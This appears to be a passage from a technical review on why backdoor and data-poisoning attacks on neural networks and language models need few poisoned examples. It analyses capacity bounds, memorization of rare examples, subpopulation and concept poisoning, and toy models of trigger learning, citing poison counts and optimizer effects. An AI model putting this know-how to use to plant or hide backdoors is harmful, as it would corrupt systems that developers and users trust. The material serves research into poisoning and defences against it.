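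### The number of poisoned examples in the theorem

The sufficiency theorem also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack. Up to a constant factor, it is

m = (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

The VC dimension (VC) is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane, because lines can separate three points that aren't in a row in every possible way, but can't do this for any four points. Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension.

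The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. Since some rule fits all the training examples, the learner ends up with one that makes no errors on the poisoned examples, which are a random sample of triggered inputs. A standard theorem then limits that rule's error on new triggered inputs, without using the clean examples. The formula is a count rule, derived four years before Souly and colleagues observed one in pretraining.

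For large networks, though, the formula is useless for estimating how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The construction by Zhang and colleagues, in which 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples, implies a VC dimension of about half the number of parameters when d is comparatively small. For such a network with 600 million parameters and a success rate of 90%, the formula gives about 3 billion poisoned examples, while 250 documents were enough in practice. The two results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one. But that number grows in proportion to model size, while the number needed in experiments stayed within the same range from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Manoj and Blum note that arguments based on VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalize.

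### Storage available and storage needed

We can compare how much information a real network can store with how much a backdoor takes up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by storing information about it. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 for those trained in 32-bit precision.

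At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters could store about 2.1 billion bits. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the random-text experiment had at most 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with a lower estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, which would still give about 470 million bits.

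A backdoor needs very little of this capacity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying one token takes about 17 bits, so a 10-token trigger and a fixed 50-token response take about 1,000 bits. Allowing ten times as much for detecting the trigger and switching the behavior gives 10,000 bits, or 0.002% of the lowest storage estimate. Even storing all 420,000 poisoned tokens from the experiment by Souly and colleagues word for word would take only about 7 million bits, or 1.5% of that estimate.

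Much smaller sets of parameters would also have room for a backdoor. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. The width of these thin matrices is the adapter's rank. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-text method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* A rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters, on a model with 500 million, stored about 1.2 million bits, and the amount was still rising when they measured it. That is over 100 times the generous estimate for a backdoor, so it is not surprising that Clarke and colleagues could install theirs with low-rank adapters.

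### When storage is scarce

Calling this capacity "spare" is misleading for a language model. Even if each of 12 billion training tokens carried only one bit, the data would contain more than five times what a model with 600 million parameters can store. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize details until their capacity is full and then replace some of them with general patterns, so a backdoor would have to displace something else.

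Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied competition for storage in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed synthetic biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birth city. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the data, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

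They explain this as a knapsack problem. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact appears, and using the same bit for web text lowers the loss by some other amount. A model that makes the best use of limited storage will store the fact only if it appears often enough to be worth more. Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns in web text, so an extra bit is worth less there and the threshold is lower. The theory predicts that

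threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is model size and α is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls as models grow. The measured exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 predicted from the loss.

If the same threshold applied to backdoors, the attacker would need to poison a fixed fraction of the data at any given model size. But with compute-optimal training, the number of poisoned documents needed would look almost constant across model sizes. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the threshold frequency falls by a factor of about 35, while the dataset grows by a factor of about 22. An attacker who needed 250 documents for the smaller model would therefore need about 160 for the larger one, a difference that is hard to distinguish from a fixed count when only three poison counts are tested.

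Under the knapsack theory, four times as much data at a fixed model size would require four times as many poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number needed grew by less than a factor of 2.5. In the fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5, a hundred times more clean data made little difference, which is further evidence against a threshold that grows in proportion to the data.

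The likely reason is that a backdoor lowers the loss much more than a biography does for the storage it takes. The facts about one person help only with text about that person, whereas one trigger rule lowers the loss on every poisoned document. Gu and colleagues did not test triggers, but they found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line through two points. The threshold therefore isn't limited to isolated facts, and a sufficiently complicated backdoor in a small model might be subject to it too.

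### Experiments that limit capacity

A developer can also limit capacity by penalizing large weights, a form of regularization. A linear classifier again shows why this could block a backdoor. Suppose its score, w·x, must be at least 1 for positive inputs and at most −1 for negative ones, and the trigger adds a vector η to a negative input so that it counts as positive. Then

w·x ≤ −1 and w·(x + η) ≥ 1, so w·η ≥ 2

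The length of w must therefore be at least 2 divided by the length of η, so a faint trigger requires large weights. If the learner doesn't allow weights that large, no available rule fits both the clean and the poisoned data. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for triggers smaller than the margin, the distance between the dividing plane and the nearest clean inputs.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, observed this effect on real images. They trained simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images per pair and usually 10% of them poisoned, and minimized

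clean loss + β × poison loss + λ × penalty on large weights

Raising β from 0 to 1 gradually introduces the poison. The classifiers learned the backdoor at a low β when the penalty was weak, but only at a β close to 1, if at all, when it was strong. In some settings, accuracy on clean images was high and the backdoor mostly failed. Larger and more visible triggers were easier to learn, which is consistent with the inequality.

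The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained neural networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs from ten classes. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poison fraction | Epochs | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every row, but the smaller one, ResNet18, also had enough capacity for the backdoor. It learned the backdoor quite well with 15% poison, and adding poisoned images doesn't increase capacity. At 5%, it had too few poisoned images to learn the backdoor reliably. The comparison involves only two networks, which also differ in depth and clean accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how the amount of poison needed changes with network size.

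*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied capacity through the rank of LoRA adapters. It fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, on six two-class tasks, either with adapters or by training all the weights. Models with adapters resisted a backdoor better than fully trained ones on most tasks, by up to 30% on some, and resistance fell as the rank rose from 4 to 512. Randomly flipped labels, however, did more damage to the models with adapters, and when classifying movie reviews, accuracy dropped markedly at ranks below about 16.

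This pattern fits the contrast between conditional and untargeted attacks. Extra capacity makes it easier both to add an exception for triggered inputs and to fit wrong labels without damaging the general rule. But storage limits are again an unlikely cause. For a weight matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, as in BERT-large, a rank-8 adapter has 16,384 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, that adapter alone could store over 30,000 bits. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the effect to how the gradients of clean and poisoned examples relate. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank adapters than for high-rank ones, so rank was not the only difference.

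Pruning reduces capacity after training. A defender runs clean inputs through the network and removes neurons that hardly respond, assuming the backdoor relies on them. When this works, it shows where the network stored the backdoor. It doesn't show how many poisoned examples the attack needed, or that the attack would have failed on a network trained without those neurons.

### Larger networks and spurious correlations

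Earlier research on misleading features had suggested that extra parameters could be harmful. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in the data were women, so gender was a spurious feature, one that correlates with the correct label without determining it. The training procedure gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group it classified worst, compared with more than 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data.

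Sagawa and colleagues argue that a small network can't rely on gender without getting the heavily weighted exceptions wrong. A large network can rely on gender and memorize the exceptions. Both this solution and one based on hair color can fit the training data perfectly, and the researchers argue that training tends to favor whichever requires less memorization.

Later work showed that this harm depends on the training method. Without the extra weights, the worst group had a high error rate at every network size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training on a range of image and language models and found that larger models did as well as smaller ones on the worst group, and sometimes better. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve accuracy on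 new data from the same source. So more parameters do not always make a network rely more on misleading features.

A backdoor trigger also differs from the spurious features in these cases because it is rare and usually has no exceptions. If training does tend to find solutions that memorize less, that would help the attacker, since one trigger rule accounts for all 250 poisoned documents. This advantage would come from which solution training finds rather than from the network's spare capacity.

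### Why room alone can't set the budget

A capacity limit can affect the poison budget only if the backdoor comes close to it. By the estimates above, both the smallest and the largest models in the pretraining experiments had capacity for tens of thousands of such rules. The 13-billion-parameter model has 22 times the capacity of the 600-million-parameter model, but the extra capacity makes no difference to a backdoor that already fits. Capacity also can't explain why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded in the same model.

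Tan and colleagues showed the same thing with other hidden information. They planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training records and trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the given answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the secrets. With a reinforcement learning method, which only rewards answers the model produces, it stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets. The adapter had the same capacity both times, so the difference came entirely from the training signal.

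Capacity may still matter indirectly if larger models learn faster from each example, and there is some evidence that they do. ResNet50 learned more of the backdoor than ResNet18 in the same number of epochs, and Hu and colleagues found higher average success rates in larger models trained on the same data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites research in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion.

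This reply replaces the original explanation with a different one. If speed of learning sets the budget, then the budget depends on how far each poisoned example moves the model toward the attacker's rule, and factors other than model size that change this should also change the budget. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, raising the learning rate cut the budget sharply with no change in the number of parameters. The reply also gives no rate at which budgets should fall as models grow. Working out that rate would require knowing how gradient descent learns a trigger from a few examples and how model size changes that process.

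## Memorization of rare examples

One possible reason training stores poisoned examples is that networks have to fit rare and odd-looking examples to do well on ordinary data, and so fit rare poisoned ones too. Spare capacity alone wouldn't explain this, since it only makes storing them possible.

### The long-tail argument

Most categories in natural data are mixtures of smaller groups, or subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones (the "long tail") make up a large share of the data. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner therefore has to memorize rare examples to be accurate.

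In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear only once. If the rest of the data doesn't help predict the label of that single example, the learner can only memorize it or ignore it. Memorizing it improves accuracy by about 1/n if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of new data, and by almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell these cases apart, because it has only one example in both.

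A scaled-down version of one of Feldman's examples shows how much accuracy a learner can lose by ignoring lone examples, which are the only ones from their subpopulation in the training set. Suppose half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in a million. A training set of 1,000 examples will contain about 684 lone examples, 184 from the larger subpopulations and 500 from the tiny ones. Getting the 184 wrong lowers accuracy on new data by 18.4 percentage points, while getting the other 500 wrong lowers it by only 0.05 points. But the learner can't tell which examples are the 184, so it has to fit all 684.

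Feldman's main inequality generalizes this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of lone examples not fitted

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. With α for the frequency of a subpopulation and E for the average over subpopulations,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

In the example, τ₁ is about 0.00027, so each lone example the learner gets wrong adds about 0.027 percentage points of error. Feldman also works through a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then alone in their subpopulation. With ten classes, failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the best achievable error rate of about 15%.

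Failing to memorize rare examples increases error very little if no subpopulation has a frequency close to 1/n. The increase also depends on labels being hard to infer from other examples. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Why a lone poisoned example gets through

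Feldman extends the argument to data with some wrong labels. The added error from not fitting a lone example is then multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that its given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. With two classes and 10% wrong labels among the lone examples, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the learner should still fit all of them, including the mislabeled ones.

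An attacker can exploit this. If they add 10 poisoned examples to the 684 lone ones, only 1.4% of the lone examples will be poisoned. A learner that ignored every lone example would avoid the poison but lose 18 points of accuracy. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

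A learner can more easily reject a wrong label in a subpopulation with many correctly labeled examples, because it can infer the right label from those. If memorization explains why poisoning takes so few examples, an attack should therefore need more of them when more clean examples lie close to the target.

### Measuring memorization

Feldman's theory describes what an accurate learner should do, which may not be what gradient descent does. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on image classifiers. They defined the memorization of training example i as

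mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The influence of example i on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image instead of on example i. Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

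About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

The results for individual test images are more relevant to poisoning. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of them depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45% but hardly changed accuracy on the other test images.

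A single training example can therefore change the answer to a single new input, which is what a narrow attack needs. The strongest influences, above 40 points, nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker. Handwritten digits, which vary much less, had only 35 influential pairs of training example and new input.

Feldman and Zhang also retrained only the last layer of a network, keeping the internal representation it had learned from all the data. In CIFAR-100, 38 training images then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. Most memorization therefore happens in the internal representation.

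### Repetition and model size in language models

Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, so even a single example contributes to many training steps. Language models process most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a single document may contribute to only one step, and it is much less certain that the model retains anything from it.

Whether a model memorizes a rare example depends partly on how often the example is repeated and how large the model is. According to the frequency threshold that Gu, Lyu and colleagues measured with synthetic biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Once a model's capacity is full, more training data leaves less room for the details of any one document.

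Unlike Feldman's ideal learner, a language model won't memorize every example that appears only once in its training data. An attacker with a narrow target should therefore need to repeat the poisoned example, but fewer times for a larger model.

### Budgets for narrow targets

Three groups of experiments show how much poison narrow attacks need in different kinds of model. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues usually divided the data into 100 clusters of examples that a network represents similarly, then attacked one cluster by adding examples from it with a wrong label. They set the number of poisoned examples relative to the number of clean examples in the cluster.

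*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on single concepts in text-to-image models. A poisoned model might draw a cat whenever the prompt mentions a dog. The attack uses no trigger, since "dog" is an ordinary word. The training sets for these models are huge, but most concepts are rare in them. In one set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns were each associated with less than 0.04% of the images.

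Contrastive training uses captioned images from the web to teach two networks, one for images and one for text, to give matching pairs similar representations. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) targeted single images by pairing the target image with captions for a wrong class.

| Source | Target | Clean training set | Clean examples near the target | Poison count | Result |
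|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Cluster of small photographs | 25,000 | about 126 | 126 | Error up 74 points |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Cluster of face photographs | 7,000 | about 29 | 29 | Error up 50 points |
| Shan and colleagues | One concept, simple mislabeling | 1 million | 2,260 on average | 500 | 77% success |
| Carlini and Terzis | One image | 3 million | not counted | 3 | 40% success |
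| Carlini and Terzis | One image | 15 million | not counted | 15 | 20% success |

These attacks need few poisoned examples compared with the whole dataset, but often not compared with the clean data near the target. The 500 mislabeled images are 0.05% of a million, but equal to 22% of the number of clean images related to the concept. The cluster attacks used one poisoned example for every clean one.

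A theorem by Jagielski and colleagues shows why one poisoned example for each clean one can be enough. It uses a simplified version of Feldman's model, in which n training examples fall into k subpopulations and the learner makes a single decision for each subpopulation. The smallest subpopulation has at most n/k examples. If an attacker adds the same number with the opposite label, the labels are tied and the learner can only guess. Real networks don't fit this model exactly, since no cluster in the experiments fell to zero accuracy even with two poisoned examples for every clean one.

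The two cluster attacks in the table are also the most successful ones, chosen after the results were known. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, error rose by an average of 52 points in the ten worst-hit clusters of small photographs, but by 8 points in the ten worst-hit clusters of movie reviews. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subpopulations of a dataset on people's incomes still differed widely in susceptibility under stronger attacks, so susceptibility must depend on more than the number of clean neighbors.

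The attack also seems to do more damage when the developer trains more of the network. On the face photographs, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 39 points when Jagielski and colleagues trained all layers, but only 13 when they trained just the last one. We'd expect this if the attack relies on memorization, since Feldman and Zhang's last-layer models memorized few images. The comparison is rough, though, because the clusters were not the same in both cases.

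### Competition from nearby clean data

*Nightshade* provides the most direct test of the memorization explanation. Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch with different amounts of clean data related to a concept, and measured how many poisoned images it took to reach a 90% attack success rate. They optimized these images to have a stronger effect than simple mislabeled ones. The number needed rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged 2% of it, which would be about 45 for a concept with 2,260 related clean images.

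A count that included images of similar concepts, such as puppies and wolves for "dog", predicted vulnerability better than how often the word itself appeared. Poisoning one concept also damaged similar ones. With 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the targeted concept and 76% on its closest neighbors, but only 5% on distant concepts, where even clean models make some errors.

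This also suggests why general damage takes so much poisoned data. Shan and colleagues attacked many concepts at once in a pretrained model, using 100 poisoned images for each. With 250 concepts poisoned, the model did worse overall than an image generator from 2017. The 25,000 poisoned images made up 20% of the update data, alongside 100,000 clean images. A model trained from scratch on a million images needed about 500 poisoned concepts, or roughly 5% of the data, for similar damage. To damage the whole model, an attacker has to outweigh the clean data in many regions instead of one. These attacks were not optimized to work together, so a better-designed untargeted attack might need less poisoned data.

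Attacking several inputs at once is easier if they lie in the same region. Jagielski and colleagues used 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, to attack sets of 30 test images. On average, the attack changed the answer for 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, and for 7.2% when they were random images of the same class.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that fewer poisoned examples are enough for a narrow attack when the target is harder to learn. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which the best possible learner would usually get the input right. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no learner can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, and still be reliable on that input. It assumes the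 attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples.

Suppose two candidate rules differ only in the label of one input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 examples. A learner needs n on the order of 10,000 clean examples to see that input once. In a training set of N = 1,000,000 examples, the input appears about 100 times. If the attacker relabels those 100 copies, the data looks exactly as it would under the other rule, so no learner can tell which rule is true. In this case, the lethal dose N/n equals the number of clean copies of the target, about 100.

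Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for tasks of this kind, in which the label of one input gives no information about the others, and for two other simple tasks. In one of those two, each class is a round cloud of points, and n is larger for inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Such inputs take less poison to attack, even with the same amount of clean data around them. This may partly explain why subpopulations of similar size differ so much.

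Where clean data barely covers the target, N/n is close to 1, so a handful of poisoned examples can be enough even in a dataset of many millions. But if the developer collects ten times as much data of the same kind, n stays the same and the number of poisoned examples needed grows tenfold. Under the conjecture, then, poisoning a fixed target takes a fixed fraction of the data, not a fixed number of examples.

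A learner can come close to this limit by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only one model. If 1,000 models all agree, an attacker has to change about 500 of their votes to change the result. Each part must contain at least n examples for its model to be accurate, so the protection can't exceed about N/n.

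Ordinary training has no such safeguard and may fail with much less poison. *Nightshade* needed only 2% as many optimized images as there were related clean images. For untargeted attacks, the conjecture may instead be too pessimistic. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that poison that works against one test input may be useless against another, so a single poison set may not work against all of them.

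### What should happen as datasets grow

The memorization explanation predicts roughly

poison count needed = r × c

where c is the number of clean examples near the target and r is the number of poisoned examples it takes to outweigh one clean one. In *Nightshade*, r was about 0.02 for optimized images. If a dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, c grows tenfold and so does the budget. If the new data is all about other subjects, the budget stays the same. The size of the whole dataset matters only through its effect on c.

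The contrastive experiments are consistent with the number of poisoned examples needed growing somewhat with dataset size. One poisoned example per million gave 40% success on the smaller dataset but only 20% on one five times larger, even though the larger dataset contained five times as many poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis describe the larger dataset as not much harder to poison. They estimated these rates from 32 models, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to differences in the datasets' content.

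Graf and colleagues found that similar numbers of poisoned texts shifted language models' preferences between two companies by similar amounts, even though one model was trained on eleven times as much data as the other. This looks like evidence against the prediction, since the larger dataset presumably also had more clean text about the companies, but the model trained on it was also eleven times larger and may have learned more from each poisoned text. Separating these effects would take an experiment that varies only the amount of clean text about the target.

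The results for pretrained image generators in *Nightshade* are harder to reconcile with the prediction. These models had already trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, so at r = 0.02 an attacker would need nearly 20,000 optimized images, but about 100 were enough. Even with simple mislabeling, 750 images gave 85% success.

The order of training probably explains this. The model was trained on the poison during an update on 100,000 new images. If the mix was the same as before, only about 160 of those images concerned a given concept. The earlier clean images had shaped the model's parameters but no longer contributed gradients. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia checkpoints, four times as much earlier clean text made no visible difference. So c should mainly count the clean examples that the model trains on alongside the poison or after it. When poison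 is spread at random through pretraining, those examples are most of the relevant clean data.

### Why this does not explain triggers

The formula also accounts for the count rule for backdoors, but only if the network already treats the trigger as what makes inputs similar. In that case, c is zero however large the dataset becomes, because no clean example contains the trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed should not grow. Otherwise, a photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner has thousands of clean neighbors, because the rest of the image is ordinary.

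Feldman's theory assumes that what a learner predicts for one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others. It takes the subpopulations as given, whereas in a backdoor attack the network has to learn to group inputs by the trigger. Carlini and Terzis measured this grouping in models trained on 3 million images, 300 of which had a patch covering less than 1% of the image. In the trained models, pairs of images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

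A reliable backdoor involves little memorization of individual examples, as Feldman and Zhang define memorization. If 250 poisoned documents are more than enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a model trained on 249 of them would almost certainly do the same on the one left out. That document's memorization score would be close to zero, because the model has learned something the documents have in common.

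Planting a trigger also takes more poisoned examples than making a network memorize a single input. In the contrastive experiments, 3 poisoned examples gave 40% success on one chosen image, while a patch that worked on new images needed about 300 for 50% success. In the face-recognition system that Chen and colleagues poisoned, the counts were 5 for a single input and about 50 for a trigger. The additional examples seem to be needed to make the trigger work on new inputs, since fitting the poisoned examples alone would not explain this tenfold to hundredfold difference.

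Nearby clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, the opposite of what we would expect from competition. In the bird-name experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean examples that closely resembled the poison but lacked the trigger made the backdoor much stronger.

Memorization could still be part of how a trigger works. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine what they memorized from rare examples with other features, and so handle combinations absent from the training data. A model that memorized a trigger's effect in one setting might apply it in another in the same way. But it would have to represent the trigger separately from the rest of the input, and fitting the poisoned examples one by one does not require that.

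## Learning the trigger as a rare but highly predictive feature

A network may need only a few examples to represent the trigger separately from the rest of the input, because the trigger is unusually predictive. It rarely appears in clean data, and the attacker's output follows it wherever it appears in training. The poisoned examples have little else in common, so their gradients partly cancel out, except for the components related to the trigger. On this account, the network learns a general rule linking the trigger to the attacker's output, and clean examples without the trigger do little to weaken that rule.

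### The count rule in a model with one trigger weight

A very small model shows how this could produce a fixed count. The derivation is our own and does not come from a published paper. The model adds up the evidence for the attacker's label:

score = w·t − m

Here t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger's weight, w, starts at zero, and m is the evidence against the attacker's label from the rest of the input. The probability of the attacker's label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), as in logistic regression. Many clean examples support m, so we can treat it as fixed.

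With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for w is −(1 − p)·t. Clean examples have t = 0, so they don't move w at all. With learning rate η and batches of B examples, each poisoned example raises w by η(1 − p)/B. Adding up these small steps over k poisoned examples gives

w + e^(w−m) − e^(−m) = η·k/B

Suppose η is 0.5, B is 10 and m is 4. Before the model learns the trigger, it gives the attacker's label a probability of 1.8%. The probability reaches 50% when w equals m, which takes k = (4 + 1 − 0.02)/0.05, or about 100 poisoned examples. After 50 examples it is only 16%, and reaching 90% takes about 304.

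The result doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, because training on them leaves w unchanged. Doubling the learning rate or the number of epochs halves the number of poisoned examples needed. The learning rate has a weaker effect in real models. For GPT-3.5, a 16-fold increase cut the number needed only 4.5-fold.

### How clean data can still matter

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the number of poisoned examples needed depend on the amount of clean data again. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of w, so a longer run erases more of what the poisoned examples added. In a very long run, w settles where the average push from the poison equals the pull of the decay. A probability of 50% then requires a poison fraction of 2λm. The table gives the number of poisoned examples needed to reach 50% in one epoch, with λ = 0.00001 and the other values as before.

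| Clean examples | Steps | Count without weight decay | Count with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 | about 140 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 100 | about 8,000 |

In this model, learning the trigger depends on the number of poisoned examples in short runs and on their fraction of the training data in long runs. The change happens when a run lasts much longer than 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Here, 1/(ηλ) is 200,000 steps. A developer could test this by varying weight decay and run length separately.

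Clean data can also raise m, because a model trained for longer is often more confident in the correct answer. By the same integral, a score that all training examples support grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. A hundred times more clean data would then add about 4.6 to m and raise the count from 100 to about 190, far less than the hundredfold increase that a fixed fraction would require.

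Finally, the trigger may share weights with ordinary inputs or occur in clean data. If c clean examples contain the trigger but have ordinary labels, they push w down while the k poisoned examples push it up. With enough training, the probability of the attacker's label approaches k/(k + c). The attacker therefore has to match the number of clean examples that contain the trigger, much as an attacker with a narrow target has to compete with clean examples near it.

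Rarity can't be the only thing that makes a good trigger, though. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-string triggers worked far better than rare ones. However, their backdoors also had to survive further training, which the one-weight model doesn't include.

### Several poisoned examples in one batch

With plain gradient descent, five poisoned examples in one batch move w about five times as far as one does, so putting them in the same batch makes almost no difference to how many are needed.

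Adaptive optimizers such as Adam behave differently because they divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealized version, the optimizer moves w by a fixed 0.05 whenever a batch contains any poison, so it takes 80 such batches to bring w to 4. That requires 80 poisoned examples if each of these batches contains one, but 400 if each contains five.

This may explain why poison density mattered in the Pythia experiments, where Souly and colleagues suspected that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. But the idealized optimizer predicts that raising the density from 10% to 50% should require five times as many poisoned examples, and they found a much smaller effect. In a real network, clean examples also send gradients through the weights that carry the trigger. Those gradients help set the scale by which Adam divides, so several poisoned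 examples together can still produce a larger step than one.

### Building the feature

A real network has no weight reserved for the trigger, so an early layer has to learn to detect it and a later layer has to learn to act on it. We can model this by replacing w with a product of two weights, a·b. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other, so learning is slow when both weights are small and speeds up as they grow.

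If both weights start at 0.1 and everything else stays the same, it takes about 64 poisoned examples to reach a probability of 50%. After 32, the probability is only 2.3%, up from 1.8% at the start. The one-weight model reached 16% after half the examples it took to reach 50%. Learning in layers therefore makes the threshold sharper, which may partly explain why 100 poisoned documents failed in pretraining and 250 succeeded.

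Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, solved an equation of the same kind for a network with one hidden layer. They assumed that each class consists of one repeated input and that the two classes activate different neurons from the start. The network's confidence in a class then depends on

‖x‖ × share of the data in that class × training time

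where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The share of the data multiplied by training time is proportional to the number of examples of that class the network has trained on so far. The solution therefore contains a count rule, although it concerns whole classes rather than triggers. It also implies that larger inputs take fewer examples. (How strongly the size of a trigger affects the budget is easier to study in exactly solvable models.)

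### How few examples a rare feature takes

Networks can learn some rare features from even fewer examples than most backdoor experiments use. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. They then added the pattern to test images and measured how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With a strong pattern of random noise, one to three examples among 50,000 or 60,000 made this happen clearly more often on all three datasets.

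This is a more sensitive measure than attack success rate because it can change without changing the predicted class. Accuracy on patterned images from other classes began to fall noticeably only with about 10 to 100 examples. The networks also trained for 70 epochs, so three examples contributed to 210 steps and count as 210 poisoned examples in the one-weight model.

Patterns that changed the image more were easier to learn. Across seven patterns, the correlation between the size of the change and the strength of the learned association ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset. Networks often failed to learn small patterns, especially the convolutional networks that researchers normally use for photographs. With fewer than 100 examples, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) could not learn even the largest of the small patterns.

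The number of parameters mattered much less. Three residual networks with 270,000 to 1.7 million parameters learned the patterns about equally well, and a 134-million-parameter network of another design was slightly less affected. This counts against spare capacity as the main explanation.

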